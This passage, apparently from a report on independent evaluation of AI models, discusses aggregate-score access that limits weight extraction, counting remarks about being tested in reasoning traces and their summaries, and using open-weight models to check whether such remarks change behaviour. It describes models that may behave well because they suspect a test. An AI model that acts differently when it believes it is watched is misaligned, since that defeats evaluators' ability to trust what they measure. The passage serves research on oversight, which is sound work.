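HellaSwag would work in a similar way. The provider would have its model score the endings of 10,000 stories and would return the share the model got right, which is less than 14 bits of information. The last layer of the largest original LLaMA model holds about 4.2 billion bits at 16 bits per weight, so a copier would need at least 300 million such scores to reconstruct it. Individual answers would reveal more than a total, and logit bias could make the attack by Carlini's group possible again, so a provider would want to return only totals, refuse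 logit bias and limit the number of runs. With those limits, protecting the weights is a poor reason to refuse to run the test.

The same approach could work for traces. The evaluator would supply a classifier that detects remarks about being tested. The provider would run it on the raw traces and the summaries and return the counts, which would show how often the summaries omit such remarks.

*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a partial precedent, a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate figures themselves. The pilot covered customers' behaviour rather than the model's probabilities, but it divided the work in the same way. OpenAI has also released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz welcomed as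 an excellent sign. A published series is useful, but it would be much more useful if evaluators could choose the text.

The weakness is that the evaluator has to trust the provider to run the right model and report the true number. An embedded evaluator could watch the code run, which would take far less time than a full assessment, or the provider could supply a cryptographic proof of the kind IMMACULATE uses for billing. The provider would also see the test questions, which doesn't matter for a public benchmark like HellaSwag but could ruin a private one. Signatories of the EU code promise not to train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and a contract for this kind of scoring would need the same clause.

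### Studying open-weight models

Researchers need no such negotiation to use an open-weight model. They can get reasoning traces and token probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the larger of the two fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which many university laboratories can afford. The strongest open models are harder to run. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 such processors just to hold the weights.

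Researchers can also intervene in ways that no closed API allows. Suppose gpt-oss writes that a scenario looks like a test and then behaves well. A researcher can delete that remark, let the model continue from the edited trace, and repeat this a hundred times. If the model misbehaves much more often without the remark, the remark was probably affecting its behaviour.

Two of the five measurements remain incomplete even with the weights. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish the training data, so evaluators still have to infer whether a model was trained on the test questions. OLMo is an exception. Having the weights also does not let evaluators check whether a commercial service counts tokens honestly, though it does give them a trusted reference for checking which model a reseller runs.

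Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in ability in December 2026. That delay hardly matters for research on calibration or on the wording of multiple-choice questions. It matters more for tests of dangerous abilities, because evaluators want to know what the newest model can do before people start using it. Raschka's comparison also leaves out the closed models that companies use only internally.

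Differences between models of similar ability are a bigger obstacle. In the experiments with filler text, Claude Opus 4.5 got much better at arithmetic, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 barely changed. An evaluator who had tested arithmetic only on those two open-weight models would have wrongly concluded that filler does almost nothing for Claude. Differences in training could produce such gaps as easily as differences in size, and outsiders know little about how closed models are trained.

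Open-weight models are more useful for testing a method than for predicting a closed model's score. A researcher can measure calibration on gpt-oss from 50 sampled replies and again from the exact probabilities, to see how large the sampling error is before using samples on GPT-6 Astra. The researcher could also have several models summarize gpt-oss's reasoning traces and count the remarks each one omits. If the summarizers omitted 30% to 80% of the remarks, nobody should treat a count from Claude's summaries as precise, though Anthropic's summarizer might fall outside that range.
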